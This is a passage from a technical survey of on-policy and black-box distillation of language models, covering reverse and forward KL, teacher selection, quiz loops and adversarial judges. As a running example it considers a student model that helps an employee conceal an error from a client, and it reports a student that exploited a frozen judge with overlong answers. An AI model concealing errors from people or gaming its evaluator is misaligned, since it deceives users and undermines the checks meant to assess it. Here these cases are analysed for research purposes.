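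Across seven mathematics tests, the method beat ordinary on-policy distillation by an average of 5.2 points with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 student, 5.1 with an 8-billion-parameter one and 4.9 with a DeepSeek student. On code, the gain was 3.9 points. The check reuses scores the teacher has already computed, so it added only 0.1 hours to a 4.4-hour run.

The filter dropped 49% of rollouts in the Qwen3 setting and 68% in the DeepSeek one, which sounds like a damning judgement on the teacher. But the expected score of a token is minus the reverse KL, so it can never be above zero, and even a good answer will tend to score slightly below it. In the Qwen3 setting, about 94% of rollouts had a negative average. At least 43 of the 49 percentage points must therefore have been correct answers with negative scores, and most of what remained was wrong answers that the teacher was discouraging. This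 fits Armandpour's finding that guidance is more useful on failed answers, and it makes it harder to blame failed answers in general for the losses in *Correcting or Continuing?*

Training on the dropped rollouts still helped. An 8-billion-parameter student trained only on these conflicting rollouts rose from 26.3% to 43.4%, compared with 44.3% when trained on all rollouts and 49.4% with the filter.

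The method needs a reliable check of the outcome. The employee's report has no answer key, and if the developer used another model to judge the reply, the filter would be only as reliable as that model.

### Letting the two models take turns

The teacher can also step in before the student's text strays too far. In *Interactive-Policy Distillation with Bidirectional Propose-and-Verify* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the two models write each training answer together.

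The student writes first. If its proposed token is among the teacher's 16 most likely, the token stays and the student continues. Otherwise the teacher replaces the token and then keeps writing until it produces one among the student's 16 most likely, and the student takes over again. Training uses reverse KL on the student's tokens and forward KL on the teacher's.

Wu's group compared this with ordinary on-policy distillation on six mathematics tests, using four pairs of Qwen3 models:

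| Teacher | Student | Ordinary on-policy | Taking turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 1.7B | 28.4% | 30.4% |
| 30B | 1.7B | 27.3% | 30.6% |
| 8B | 4B | 39.1% | 41.4% |
| 30B | 4B | 40.7% | 42.3% |

With ordinary training, the smallest student did worse under the 30-billion-parameter teacher than under the 4-billion one. That disadvantage disappeared when the teacher and student took turns writing. With the 30-billion teacher, the student also did better after 60 steps of turn-taking than after 279 steps of ordinary training. The saving in computation is smaller than the reduction in steps, because the teacher has to write as well as score. Wu's group built software to run both models together, and in one test it produced text at least 21 times as fast as a simple setup with two separate programs.

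This is more interactive than scoring alone, because the teacher changes what the student reads next. It is also closer to static distillation, because the student no longer writes all of the training text. The teacher still gives no reasons. In the employee's case, the teacher might not intervene at all, because a token with a probability of 0.01 could easily be among its 16 most likely.

Another remedy is to train the teacher before distillation. *Meet Students Where They Are* (2026) and *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?* (2026) both train the teacher to finish student-written openings, rewarding it for reaching the right answer. They then freeze its weights and use it as the teacher in ordinary on-policy distillation.

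### Which teachers help

A high test score doesn't make a model a good teacher. Li and colleagues gave the same 1.7-billion-parameter student two 4-billion-parameter teachers with broadly similar scores. The better teacher's most likely tokens overlapped more with the student's at the start. With the other teacher, the overlap eventually reached the same level, but the student's accuracy stayed lower. Li's group concluded that the teacher and student need compatible ways of reasoning, by which they mean in practice that both models give high probability to similar next tokens in the same situation.

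In successful training, the share of likely tokens that the student and teacher had in common rose from about 72% to 91%. Training only on these shared tokens worked nearly as well as training on all of the student's likely tokens, so on-policy distillation seems mainly to shift probability among tokens that are already likely for the student. If the teacher's likely tokens are unlikely for the student, static distillation can first make them more likely. Li's group fine-tuned a student on 200,000 teacher-written answers before the on-policy stage, and it performed much better than a student that skipped this step.

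The teacher must also have something new to teach. Larger models from the student's family, trained in the same way, helped little, while teachers with additional reinforcement learning helped much more. This may partly explain the failure in *Correcting or Continuing?*, where the main teacher was a larger model from the student's family.

In Li's most worrying experiment for an older model teaching its successor, the student was a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had improved through reinforcement learning, and the teacher was the same model before that training. The student lost almost exactly what it had gained. A 7-billion-parameter teacher from the same family had the same effect, even though it scored slightly higher than the student.

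Thinking Machines used the same pull to restore a model's instruction-following. It trained on ordinary chat prompts, and the model kept its newer knowledge. Choosing prompts where the older model is still better may therefore limit the damage, although neither experiment tested this directly.

A suitable teacher can help even with problems it gets wrong. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty*, took two possible teachers for each of two students and collected 7,000 problems that both teachers had solved and 7,000 that both had failed. They then trained the student on each set and measured the change in its average score on six mathematics competitions, in percentage points:

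| Student | Teacher | Both teachers failed | Both teachers solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 1.5B | 1.5B with extra reinforcement learning | +6.1 | +4.4 |
| DeepSeek 1.5B | 7B without it | 0.0 | −0.6 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 4B with extra reinforcement learning | +13.7 | +13.4 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 8B without it | +1.2 | +0.2 |

"Failed" here means one wrong attempt, so the teachers could probably have solved some of these problems on another try. Even so, the choice of teacher mattered far more than whether it got the training problems right. Like the experiment with one calculus limit, this result suggests that the student learns a general way of reasoning.

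Yang and Tang's group thinks that part of this is the teacher's pattern of uncertainty, meaning where in an answer it spreads its probability over several continuations and where it favors one. The group tested this by building an artificial teacher from the DeepSeek student's own probabilities. At each position, the group sharpened or flattened those probabilities until they were as spread out as the good teacher's, without changing the student's ranking of the tokens. The student already matched its unaltered probabilities, so they would have taught it nothing. With the altered ones, it gained 2.2 points in 100 steps, compared with 4.8 from the good teacher. Giving a good teacher a poor teacher's pattern reduced the gain but left most of it, so the teacher's preferences among tokens matter too.

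The pattern may also help a developer choose a teacher. Across ten pairs of models, the student gained more when its uncertainty and the teacher's rose and fell together less before training. The rank correlation between this mismatch and the gain was 0.98, while the correlation between the teacher's own test score and the gain was about zero. The relationship must have a limit, because two models with nothing in common would also show a large mismatch, and Li's results suggest they would make a poor pair. There were only ten pairs, all trained on mathematics with teachers of at most 8 billion parameters, so the results don't show where that limit lies, or whether a model can learn in the same way when to hesitate over a request like the employee's.

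## Controlled comparisons of student-written and teacher-written training text

Comparisons of on-policy and static distillation often change not only who writes the training text but also the direction of the KL divergence, the learning rate or, as in the Thinking Machines test on AIME'24, the teacher. When on-policy distillation does better, the student's own text is therefore only one possible reason. To isolate its effect, an experimenter has to change only the writer.

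### Changing one thing at a time

Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, ran a controlled comparison using Llama teachers with 8 billion parameters and students with 1 billion. The tasks were medical questions, science questions and Countdown, a puzzle in which the student combines three given numbers to reach a target. For each task, they first trained a separate teacher, so that the student could learn something from it, and then froze it. They trained students on teacher-written or student-written answers, with forward or reverse KL, at a learning rate of 0.00001 or 0.00005. Each run lasted 150 steps, and they repeated every combination with three random seeds. All the students learned from the teacher's full probabilities, so even those trained on teacher-written answers received more information than a black-box teacher could provide.

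Averaged over the three tasks, the best on-policy combination scored 72% and the best static one 73%. The direction of KL mattered much more than who wrote the text. Forward KL scored 71% to 73% with either source of text and at either learning rate, while reverse KL ranged from 35% to 72%.

The researchers measured forgetting on seven tests of other abilities, including programming and following instructions. At the lower learning rate, the average score changed by at most 1.3 points. At the higher rate, it fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points, and on-policy and static students differed only modestly. In a finer sweep of learning rates on Countdown, the static students forgot slightly less in nearly every comparison. With forward KL, students learned the new task about as well at the lower rate as at the higher one.

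These patterns largely held for a pair of Qwen2.5 models, and for Countdown students trained on sampled tokens instead of full probabilities. By default, the researchers sampled the teacher's text at a lower temperature than the student's, which makes a model favour its most likely tokens more strongly. When they swapped the temperatures on the medical task, the forward KL results at the lower learning rate barely changed (67.0% to 66.7% on-policy, 68.2% to 68.0% static). Static training with reverse KL rose from 5.7% to 27.0%, which shows how much reverse KL can depend on the training text.

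### Why reverse KL depends on the writer

The explanation lies in the gradients, which give the change in the loss as each logit rises. Training moves the logit the opposite way. Write p for the student's probabilities and q for the teacher's at one position, and D for the reverse KL there. The gradients for token j are

Forward KL: p(j) − q(j)

Reverse KL: p(j) · [ ln( p(j) / q(j) ) − D ]

This example returns to the student that nearly always begins its reply to the employee with "Sure". The last two columns give the push on each logit, which is the gradient with its sign reversed.

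| | Student | Teacher | Forward KL push | Reverse KL push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 0.900 | 0.005 | −0.895 | −0.216 |
| "Certainly" | 0.098 | 0.005 | −0.093 | +0.194 |
| "I" | 0.001 | 0.495 | +0.494 | +0.011 |
| "Telling" | 0.001 | 0.495 | +0.494 | +0.011 |

Forward KL pushes up the probability of the honest openings about 44 times as strongly as reverse KL does. Reverse KL multiplies each token's gradient by the student's own probability for that token, so a token the student almost never produces gets almost no push, even if the teacher assigns it a high probability.

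Suppose the teacher writes the rest of the training text. Under forward KL, the student soon learns to open with "I" or "Telling", and the teacher's text then matches what it will have to continue. Under reverse KL, the student may keep opening with "Sure" while training on continuations of replies it never starts. Student-written text would at least train it on what follows "Sure", where it might learn to back out after agreeing.

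Reverse KL's second weakness is that its gradients have no upper limit, so a few unusual prefixes can dominate an update. If the student splits its probability evenly between two tokens and the teacher gives one of them a probability of one in a billion, the reverse KL gradient on that token's logit is about 5.2, and the logarithm in reverse KL makes it grow without bound as the teacher's probability approaches zero. The forward KL gradient on the same logit is 0.5. Forward KL gradients on logits always lie between −1 and 1, so replacing a small share of the training text can change the average update only slightly, provided that the logits don't respond too sharply to the weights. Gradient clipping, which limits the size of each update, helped to stabilise reverse KL in these experiments, and accuracy fell substantially without it.

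Piskorz and colleagues tested the argument by blending the teacher's and student's probabilities to produce training text anywhere between the two models' own, and somewhat beyond either end. With forward KL, accuracy on Countdown stayed above 80% across the whole range. With reverse KL at the lower learning rate, students did well when trained on text close to the student's own but badly on text close to the teacher's. At the higher rate, reverse KL training was unstable and sometimes collapsed.

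Runs with similar final scores could still differ greatly during training. On science questions, much of the text from on-policy students using forward KL was incoherent around steps 10 to 20. The KL was low at that stage because student and teacher both spread their probability over a huge number of tokens. By step 50, the students nevertheless answered 37% of the questions correctly when sampled at a lower temperature.

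### Where student-written text helped

Student-written text showed its clearest benefit on harder puzzles. The researchers trained the Countdown students on puzzles with three numbers and tested them on puzzles with four. At the lower learning rate, training on student-written text gave 10–15% higher accuracy than teacher-written text with both directions of KL. Combined with reverse KL, student-written text also reduced incidental copying of the teacher's style.

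The head start on harder puzzles didn't reliably last. When the researchers gave the students 300 steps of reinforcement learning on four-number puzzles, those distilled with reverse KL at the lower rate improved quickly and then collapsed. Static students trained with either forward KL at the lower rate or reverse KL at the higher one began near 0% but finished with the highest rewards.

Short answers may also have hidden an advantage of on-policy training. The teachers' answers in the three main tasks averaged 94 to 135 tokens, which leaves little room for one mistake to lead to another. So the researchers ran a further test on mathematics problems with answers averaging 622 tokens. On-policy training with reverse KL did best there, raising the score on a standard test from 53.1% to 59.0%. We would expect this result if errors compound, but each condition was run only once, and each reported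 score was the best of several checkpoints on the test itself. The amount of forgetting still varied with the learning rate.

### Old text, new text and half-finished actions

Student-written text need not be regenerated during training. In *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026) had each student answer the training problems once, before training, and had the teacher score those answers. They then trained the student on this fixed set, with the same loss, prompts and learning rate as in ordinary on-policy distillation. They compared the two methods on 17 pairs of models with up to 235 billion parameters, all trained on mathematics. The fixed set did better in 14 pairs, by as much as 13 points, and was at most 2.6 points behind in the other three. For a 14-billion-parameter student, 100 training steps took 63 GPU-hours with the fixed set and 480 with ordinary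 on-policy distillation.

The advantage was largest in student-teacher pairs whose likely tokens overlapped least. In those pairs, the new answers the student wrote during training tended to become longer and full of self-corrections, and some never reached a conclusion. The student's original answers were shorter and closer to what the teacher might have written.

Who wrote the text still affected accuracy, which was lower in the two pairs where Zhao and colleagues replaced the student's old answers with the teacher's. This agrees with the gradient argument, since their loss is the one used to approximate reverse KL. But the token score averages to reverse KL only if the student chose the tokens, so changing the writer also changed what the loss measured. Piskorz's group had avoided this problem by computing KL separately from the text. Zhao and colleagues' method needs a student that can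 already answer reasonably well. Ordinary on-policy distillation did better with a student that had only been pre-trained, so a developer might have to give a new model some basic training before saving its answers.

An agent acts, reads the result and acts again, so the student may have taken the earlier actions while the teacher writes the current one, or the reverse. In *Beyond On-Policy vs. Off-Policy*, Gao, Zou and Marttinen (2026) tested all four combinations of student and teacher for the earlier and current actions, using three models of 8 to 14 billion parameters on four kinds of task, including office work and online shopping. The teacher was a frozen copy of the starting student that could also read advice about the task.

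Of the single combinations, the student's earlier actions followed by an action from the teacher had the highest success rate in 10 of the 12 settings. Having the student write both was worst in all 12, scoring 3.6 to 14.4 points below that combination. More than 80% of the sampled student histories contained an uncorrected mistake that the teacher could address, compared with less than 20% of teacher histories. The teacher had little room to change course when the student had already written the reasoning and half of the operation. In that case, the 8-billion-parameter teacher continued appropriately 56% of the time, compared with 80% when it wrote the whole action.

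In the employee's case, the student would send its evasive draft, and the teacher would then write the entire next reply. Fully student-written text was still useful in small amounts. With the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, an equal mixture of all four combinations beat the best single one by 0.5 to 3.3 points, and delaying most of the fully student-written text until later in training helped further.

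### Learning new skills and facts without forgetting

In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) provide some of the evidence that on-policy training protects against forgetting. They used on-policy self-distillation, in which the teacher was a running average of the student's recent versions and only the teacher saw the worked examples. They mainly compared this with ordinary fine-tuning on the worked examples, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

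On three new skills (answering chemistry questions, calling software tools and answering medical questions), self-distillation scored higher than fine-tuning and lost much less on six tests of general ability. A model taught the three skills in turn by self-distillation kept the earlier ones, whereas the fine-tuned model lost each skill once training moved to the next.

The new facts came from Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, which the model couldn't have seen before. The model answered 89% of questions fully correctly after self-distillation and 80% after fine-tuning. On indirect questions, such as which countries needed international aid that year, the scores were 98% and 80%. Self-distillation took about 2.5 times as much computation as fine-tuning and four times as long.

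This comparison changed several things at once. The fine-tuned student learned to reproduce fixed answers, which GPT-4o had written in the chemistry task, while the self-distilled student wrote its own text and learned to match the probabilities of a teacher much like itself. On the tool task, that teacher's KL divergence from the original model was about half that of the fine-tuned student after training. Matching the teacher therefore required smaller changes, which might reduce forgetting regardless of who wrote the text.

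Shenfeld and colleagues ran a fairer control on the tool task. They had the same kind of teacher, which could see the worked examples, write a fixed set of answers, then trained students on either the text or the teacher's probabilities. Both versions beat ordinary fine-tuning but fell short of on-policy training. This is evidence for student-written text, though from a single task.

In the test on new facts, the information given to the teacher made a bigger difference. The student that scored 89% had a teacher with both the article and a worked answer. When the teacher had only the article, the on-policy student scored 75%, less than the 80% from ordinary fine-tuning. Model size also mattered, because this kind of teacher has to make good use of its example. On chemistry questions, a 3-billion-parameter model did worse with self-distillation than with fine-tuning, but a 7-billion-parameter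 model scored 4 points higher with self-distillation, and a 14-billion-parameter model scored 7 points higher.

*Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) challenges the result on forgetting more directly. It shows that with lower learning rates and smaller batches, ordinary fine-tuning can make similar gains with little or no forgetting and become competitive with self-distillation. Shenfeld's group had tried several settings for each method and kept the one that scored highest on the new task, regardless of what the model forgot. Self-distillation could be less sensitive to learning rate and batch size, but it also forgot badly under some settings. Given these findings and the Piskorz results, the learning rate is the first thing to check when a student forgets.

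### How far the lessons carry

A student may match its teacher on the training task but differ from it on other tasks. In *Every Coin Has Two Sides*, Li, Kong and colleagues (2026) trained students on-policy on English mathematics problems and found that they also improved in Chinese and on chains of problems where one answer feeds into the next. Training on mathematics prompts improved coding, and training on coding or science prompts improved mathematics.

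This happened mainly when teacher and student came from the same pre-trained base model. One 7-billion-parameter student was trained separately with two teachers. The 14-billion-parameter teacher, from a different base, scored higher on mathematics than the 7-billion-parameter teacher from the student's own base, but it produced a much weaker student, with almost no gain on the chained problems. During training, the overlap between the teacher's and student's likely tokens rose markedly when they shared a base and stayed flat or fell when they did not. An older model teaching a separately pre-trained successor would be the less favourable case, and the developer might need prompts covering every area where the lesson should apply.

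Broad transfer also passes on a teacher's weaknesses. One teacher was worse at science than its student, and the student's science score fell even when all the prompts were about mathematics. When Li and Kong's group assigned one teacher to mathematics and another to science and instruction-following, the student's scores moved towards those of the teacher with more prompts, even in subjects assigned to the other teacher. The group warns against treating the division of prompts among teachers as a safety boundary.

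Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found more serious limits on harder problems in *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*. In a small synthetic test, the teacher had learned through reinforcement learning to solve arithmetic problems of 11 to 14 steps. The student picked up 93–96% of the teacher's improvement on problems of that length, but only 76–86% on problems of 15 to 17 steps.

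Qwen3-8B students distilled from one or more teachers on narrow sets of mathematics problems reached 96–103% of the teachers' scores on familiar tests, but ended up 2.5–16.3% below their own starting scores on harder competition tests. Some of this loss came from the teachers, which had specialised through reinforcement learning and had lost even more. Students of Qwen3-32B, a generally stronger teacher, reached 99.3% of its score on the familiar tests but still fell 3.0 percentage points below their starting level on the harder ones.

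The size of the loss under the specialised teachers is partly due to how Wang and colleagues sorted the tests. They counted a test as familiar only if all three specialised teachers kept more than 97% of the starting model's score on it, so the "unfamiliar" group contains the tests on which at least one teacher had got worse. This objection applies less to the result with Qwen3-32B, because the sorting didn't depend on that teacher's scores.

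Skills learned separately didn't always combine. After on-policy training on code and on long documents, one student improved at both, but its score on coding tasks that involved long documents stayed at 44%. Its two teachers scored 50% and 58% on those tasks. Across three such combinations, students scored 18–24% lower than the best teacher.

Neither of these studies includes a student trained by static distillation in its main comparisons. Wang's group compared on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning, and on average the distilled students forgot less. Their results show where students trained by on-policy distillation fall short of their teacher, but not whether training on teacher-written text would have done better or worse.

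Training on more varied prompts reversed much of the damage. When the group replaced 10% of the simple problems with more varied ones and kept Qwen3-32B as the teacher, the student beat its starting score on all five mathematics tests. For the two hardest tests, this score counted a problem as solved if any of eight attempts succeeded, which is more lenient than the average used earlier. Using the original model as a second teacher could also help. In a run with a specialised mathematics teacher, the group added coding prompts scored by the original model. The student's result on AIME'25 rose by 6.7 points to 67.5%, above both the original model and the specialised teacher, while its score on the simple problems fell by 0.2 points.

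## Targeted questions and adversarial judges

Companies that sell access to their strongest models often return only text, so a developer can't use those models to score a student token by token. Token scoring is also awkward when the teacher and student split text into different tokens, as an older model and its successor may. But a teacher can still respond to the student through text alone. It can test the student and write new lessons where the student did badly, or the developer can use the teacher's answers to train another model that judges the student's writing.

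### Quizzing the student

Jiang, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Lion*, built the first quiz loop of this kind for large language models. The student was a LLaMA model with 7 or 13 billion parameters, and ChatGPT played every other part. Each round had three stages:

1. ChatGPT answers the current set of instructions, and the student trains on the answers.
2. The student and ChatGPT both answer every instruction collected so far. ChatGPT marks each pair of answers for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail. It does this twice, with the answers in the opposite order the second time, because the order can sway a model's marks. An instruction counts as hard if ChatGPT's own answer beats the student's by an average of at least 1.0.
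3. ChatGPT writes new instructions, half of them modelled on hard ones and half on easy ones. A program drops any that overlap too much with existing instructions, and the rest become the next training set.

The loop began with 52,000 instructions and added 6,000 in each of three rounds.

The 7-billion-parameter student scored 32.0% on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, with a threshold of 1.0, but 26.5% with a threshold of zero. At zero, an instruction counts as hard whenever ChatGPT does at least as well as the student, so the loop does little targeting. Raising the threshold from 1.0 to 2.0 lowered the score slightly, to 31.3%, which Jiang's group attributes to less variety among the hard instructions.

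The easy instructions are there to add variety and to keep the student from forgetting what it can already do. Jiang's group tested several mixtures with the smaller student. The open-ended score is the total mark GPT-4 gives the student, as a percentage of the total it gives ChatGPT. AGIEval consists of questions from exams such as law school admission tests.

| Hard to easy | Open-ended questions | AGIEval | BIG-Bench Hard |
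|---|---|---|---|
| All hard | 89.6 | 24.3 | 30.8 |
| 2 to 1 | 93.0 | 25.7 | 33.1 |
| 1 to 1 | 93.8 | 26.3 | 32.0 |
| 1 to 2 | 91.8 | 23.9 | 29.6 |
| All easy | 90.0 | 22.1 | 24.3 |

The larger student reached 98% of ChatGPT's score on the open-ended questions but only about 73% on the two reasoning tests. Gudibande and colleagues found this gap between style and ability in the same year. The student still beat Vicuna-13B, another imitation of ChatGPT, by 5 points on AGIEval and 13 on BIG-Bench Hard. Training one student took about 450,000 requests to ChatGPT and cost nearly $900.

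Suppose the student helps the employee with her report by listing the correct figures in an appendix as "updated", without mentioning that the client received wrong ones. The teacher offers to draft an honest note instead. If the referee gives the teacher an average of 9 out of 10 and the student 7.5, the gap is 1.5 and the request counts as hard. But concealment isn't one of the referee's four criteria, so a referee impressed by a fluent and detailed report might give the student 8.5, and the request would then count as easy.

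Even when the quiz catches the error, the next lesson may not address it, because the teacher writes the new instruction from the old one without seeing either answer. It might write a request to hide a missed deadline from a client, which would test the same weakness, or a request for help with a weekly sales summary, which wouldn't. The student then learns from another of the teacher's model answers, which shows how the teacher handles a similar case but not what was wrong with the student's own report.

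### Writing new examples around mistakes

In *LLM2LLM*, Lee, Wattanawong and colleagues (2024) graded the student with an answer key instead of a referee. They trained a Llama-2-7B student on a small set of examples, tested it on the same set, and had GPT-3.5 write one new example for each one the student still got wrong. They then retrained the student from scratch on the enlarged set and repeated the cycle ten times.

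Starting from only 74 school mathematics problems, ordinary fine-tuning scored 1.0%, while LLM2LLM, which used 391 new problems, scored 19.6%. With all 7,473 problems, the scores were 36.0% and 41.2%, so the method helps most when examples are scarce.

The student scored higher when it was tested repeatedly. Ten rounds of testing, starting from 100 problems, produced 471 new ones, and the student scored 23.7%. It scored 16.3% when GPT-3.5 wrote a similar number all at once, and 18.1% when all of the original problems were rephrased, regardless of what it got wrong. On a set of legal questions, the targeted method beat rephrasing by only about one point.

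GPT-3.5 based its new examples only on the original ones, because some of the examples it wrote contained logical errors. When Lee's group let it build on its own examples too, the number of new problems in the training set grew to about 4,300 and the score fell to 18.3%.

The teacher in LLM2LLM is given the correct answer along with the question, so it only has to write a similar problem and doesn't need to be able to solve the original. That would suit an older model teaching a stronger successor, but the choice of teacher still mattered. With 74 starting problems, students scored 11.8% with Llama-2-70B as the teacher and 19.8% with GPT-4-Turbo. The method also needs a reliable way to tell when the student is wrong, which the employee's request doesn't provide.

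### Finding weak points without a referee

Later methods mostly still quiz the student but change how they find its weak points. *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models* (Kessler, Xia and colleagues, 2025) compared several rules for choosing problems, using four student models and four sets of mathematics and logic problems. In each round, a rule picked 1,000 problems, and a teacher, usually GPT-4o, wrote a similar new problem for each and answered it.

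For the same number of new examples, selecting problems based on the student's current state worked better than writing the whole set in advance. But selecting by a teacher's scores, obtained much as in Lion, did no better than a rule that needs far less compute, and often did worse. That rule picks the problems the student was least sure about, judged by the probability it gave to the tokens of its own answer. The teacher's new problems also tended to be hard for the student, so the teacher did follow the selection.

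This rule may transfer badly to questions of conduct, where a student can be confidently wrong. A student that opens its reply to the employee with "Sure" 90% of the time is more certain than one that does so a third of the time, so the rule would be more likely to skip the first student, which needs the lesson more.

*Pedagogically-Inspired Data Synthesis for Language Model Knowledge Distillation* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that tests the student topic by topic. If the teacher scores P on a topic and the student scores S, the gap is (P − S)/P, and a topic needs attention when the gap exceeds 0.3. The method works out how topics depend on each other, teaches the prerequisites first, and keeps writing remedial lessons until the student reaches 90% of the teacher's score. He and colleagues report improvements over earlier methods of 19.2% on a mathematics test and 22.3%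 on a coding test.

Measuring the gap this way can only identify topics on which the teacher does better. If the teacher scores 80% and the student 50%, the gap is 0.375 and the topic goes on the list. If they score 40% and 35%, the gap is 0.125 and the topic stays off the list, even though both models do poorly on it.

*Ask to Distill* (2026) combines quizzing with on-policy distillation. It trains a copy of the student to write questions on which the student and teacher disagree most, token by token, and then uses those questions for on-policy distillation. This requires the teacher's probabilities, so it doesn't work with a black-box teacher. Researchers are still developing quizzing methods, but these newer ones use test scores, uncertainty or token disagreement, rather than a referee's overall mark, to find the student's weak points. They have mainly been shown to work on reasoning,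 code and following instructions.

### A judge trained alongside the student

A quiz affects which questions the student sees, but the student still trains on the teacher's text. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) introduced Generative Adversarial Distillation (GAD), which trains the student on its own answers. On-policy distillation does this too, but GAD uses a learned judge in place of the teacher's probabilities.

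The judge is a copy of the student with an extra layer that outputs one score for a whole answer. Its job is to tell the teacher's answers from the student's. For a prompt with teacher's answer T and student's answer S, write D(T) and D(S) for the judge's scores. Both models train on the same quantity:

V = average of −ln σ( D(T) − D(S) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The judge is trained to make V small and the student to make it large, so researchers call this a minimax game. If the judge scores the two answers equally, V is ln 2, or about 0.69. If it scores the teacher's answer 2 points higher, V falls to about 0.13. The judge therefore learns to detect anything that distinguishes the teacher's answers from the student's, and the student learns to give answers that raise D(S).

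Training starts with a warm-up, in which the student fine-tunes on the teacher's answers for one pass through the data while the judge practises telling the two models apart. The game then runs for two more passes. At each step, the student writes eight answers to a prompt and the judge scores them. The developer converts each score r into

A = (r − the group's mean score) / the group's standard deviation

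and training makes answers with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. This is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm called GRPO. The judge then updates on the same answers.

Warming up both models helped. A 7-billion-parameter student scored 50.8 with the full method, 49.7 without its own warm-up, and 49.0 without the judge's warm-up, slightly below ordinary static distillation.

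Ye's group used GPT-5-Chat as the teacher, with about 200,000 prompts from real conversations. To test the students, GPT-4o wrote its own answer to each question and then marked both answers out of ten. The score is the student's share of the total marks, so 50 means a tie with GPT-4o. These are the results for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, with LMSYS as the test most like the training data:

| Test | Student before training | Static distillation | GAD | GPT-5-Chat (teacher) |
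|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 | 51.7 |
| Dolly | 49.1 | 48.2 | 50.4 | 49.8 |
| SelfInst | 49.4 | 49.4 | 51.1 | 49.7 |
| Vicuna | 50.0 | 49.7 | 51.6 | 49.9 |

The GAD student beat its teacher, GPT-5-Chat, on all four tests, but on Vicuna it was already level with the teacher before training. On LMSYS, if GPT-4o's answers earned 8 out of 10, the untrained student would get 8.0, GPT-5-Chat about 8.6 and the GAD student about 8.7. A test that puts a 14-billion-parameter model so close to GPT-5-Chat gives little evidence about whether the student has caught up with its teacher.

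Length may account for some of the gain. On LMSYS, the GAD student's answers averaged 439 tokens, compared with 329 for the teacher and 322 for the student before training. But human raters also preferred the GAD students. In almost every comparison with the untrained or statically distilled version, GAD won more than half the time and lost less than 30% of the time.

### How a judge rewards resemblance

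The judge never learns which answers are good. It learns which answers came from the teacher, and the two can differ.

Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, worked out the score that an ideal judge would give. In the notation used earlier, with q for the teacher's probabilities and p for the student's, it is

D(y) = ln q(y | x) − ln p(y | x) + a constant for each prompt

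Apart from the constant, this is the sum of the token scores that the answer would receive in on-policy distillation. An ideal judge would therefore recover, from text alone, the same overall preference that a developer can compute directly from the teacher's probabilities. It would also have the same weakness, because it scores an answer highly if the teacher is more likely than the student to give it, whatever the reason.

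For example, suppose the teacher tells the employee to disclose the error in 90% of its answers and the student does so in 45%. The teacher also likes to end with an offer to shorten the draft, which it does 80% of the time and the student 10%. If the two habits are independent and nothing else differs, disclosure adds ln(0.9/0.45), or 0.69, and the closing offer adds ln(0.8/0.1), or 2.08. The four kinds of answer score as follows:

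| | With the closing offer | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Discloses the error | +2.77 | −0.81 |
| Hides the error | +0.37 | −3.21 |

The judge correctly ranks the honest answer with the teacher's usual closing offer highest. But it ranks a cover-up with that offer above an honest answer without it, because the offer is a better clue than honesty to who wrote the answer.

This distortion should fade. Once the student makes the closing offer 80% of the time, the offer no longer identifies the teacher, and an ideal judge would rely on the remaining differences. A real student may never get that far, because training stops or because it can't match some of the teacher's habits. As with token scores, the judge would start to favour cover-ups if the student began hiding the error less often than the teacher does.

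The fading depends on the judge continuing to learn. When Ye's group froze the judge before training the student against it, the student began to exploit it after about 300 steps, writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens that looked little like the teacher's. A judge that keeps training can learn to identify such long answers as the student's.

The GAD student copied less of the teacher's exact wording than the statically distilled student did, and it scored higher. Ye's group concluded that it had learned the teacher's overall style rather than its phrases. Style, whether overall or in phrasing, is a poor substitute for judgement when the aim is to pass on values, and the judge's training does not distinguish style from judgement.

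### Why training becomes unstable

If the judge becomes too good at recognizing the student's answers, it gives all eight similarly low scores, and the small differences between those scores may have little to do with quality. GRPO then divides by the scores' standard deviation, which magnifies these differences to the same scale as large ones, so training may largely follow noise.

This could explain GAD's poor results on mathematics. In *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026), GAD raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 student's score on AIME'24 only from 24.2% to 27.5%. Having the teacher mark each answer raised it to 62.5%. Hong's group suggests that the judge could easily tell the student from the teacher because the student started so far behind, but didn't test this explanation.

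The judge can also forget how to recognise faults that the student has stopped making, because it learns from the student's latest answers, which change after every update. Suppose the student switches from hiding the employee's error to refusing to help her at all. The judge then trains only on refusals, so if the student drifts back to cover-ups, the judge may score them inaccurately for a while.

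Ma's group therefore kept a pool of 4,096 past comparisons between the teacher and student and drew half of each judge training batch from it. The student still trained only on its new answers. The pool holds about 16 steps' worth of comparisons, out of 748 steps in total, so the past comparisons used to train the judge are fairly recent.

Mixing in old answers also makes the judge's scores change less when the student changes suddenly. In an example from Ma's group, the teacher gives one kind of answer 80% of the time and the student currently gives it 20%. An ideal judge would score that kind 2.77 points above the alternative. If half of the comparisons come from a recent period when the student gave it half the time, the difference falls to 2.01.

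With GPT-5-Chat as the teacher, the pool improved average scores by 1.0 to 2.0 points over ordinary GAD, across two students and three examiner models. In the training run that Ma's group examined most closely, the judge's accuracy at recognising the student's new answers fell below chance once, compared with six times under ordinary GAD.

GAD itself looks less impressive in the same experiments. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 student, ordinary GAD beat static distillation by 0.5, 0.1 or 1.9 points, depending on the examiner. The judge in the ordinary run could still distinguish the student from GPT-5-Chat 89% of the time on average, so two models can get similar marks from an examiner without writing alike.

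### One set of old answers instead of a judge

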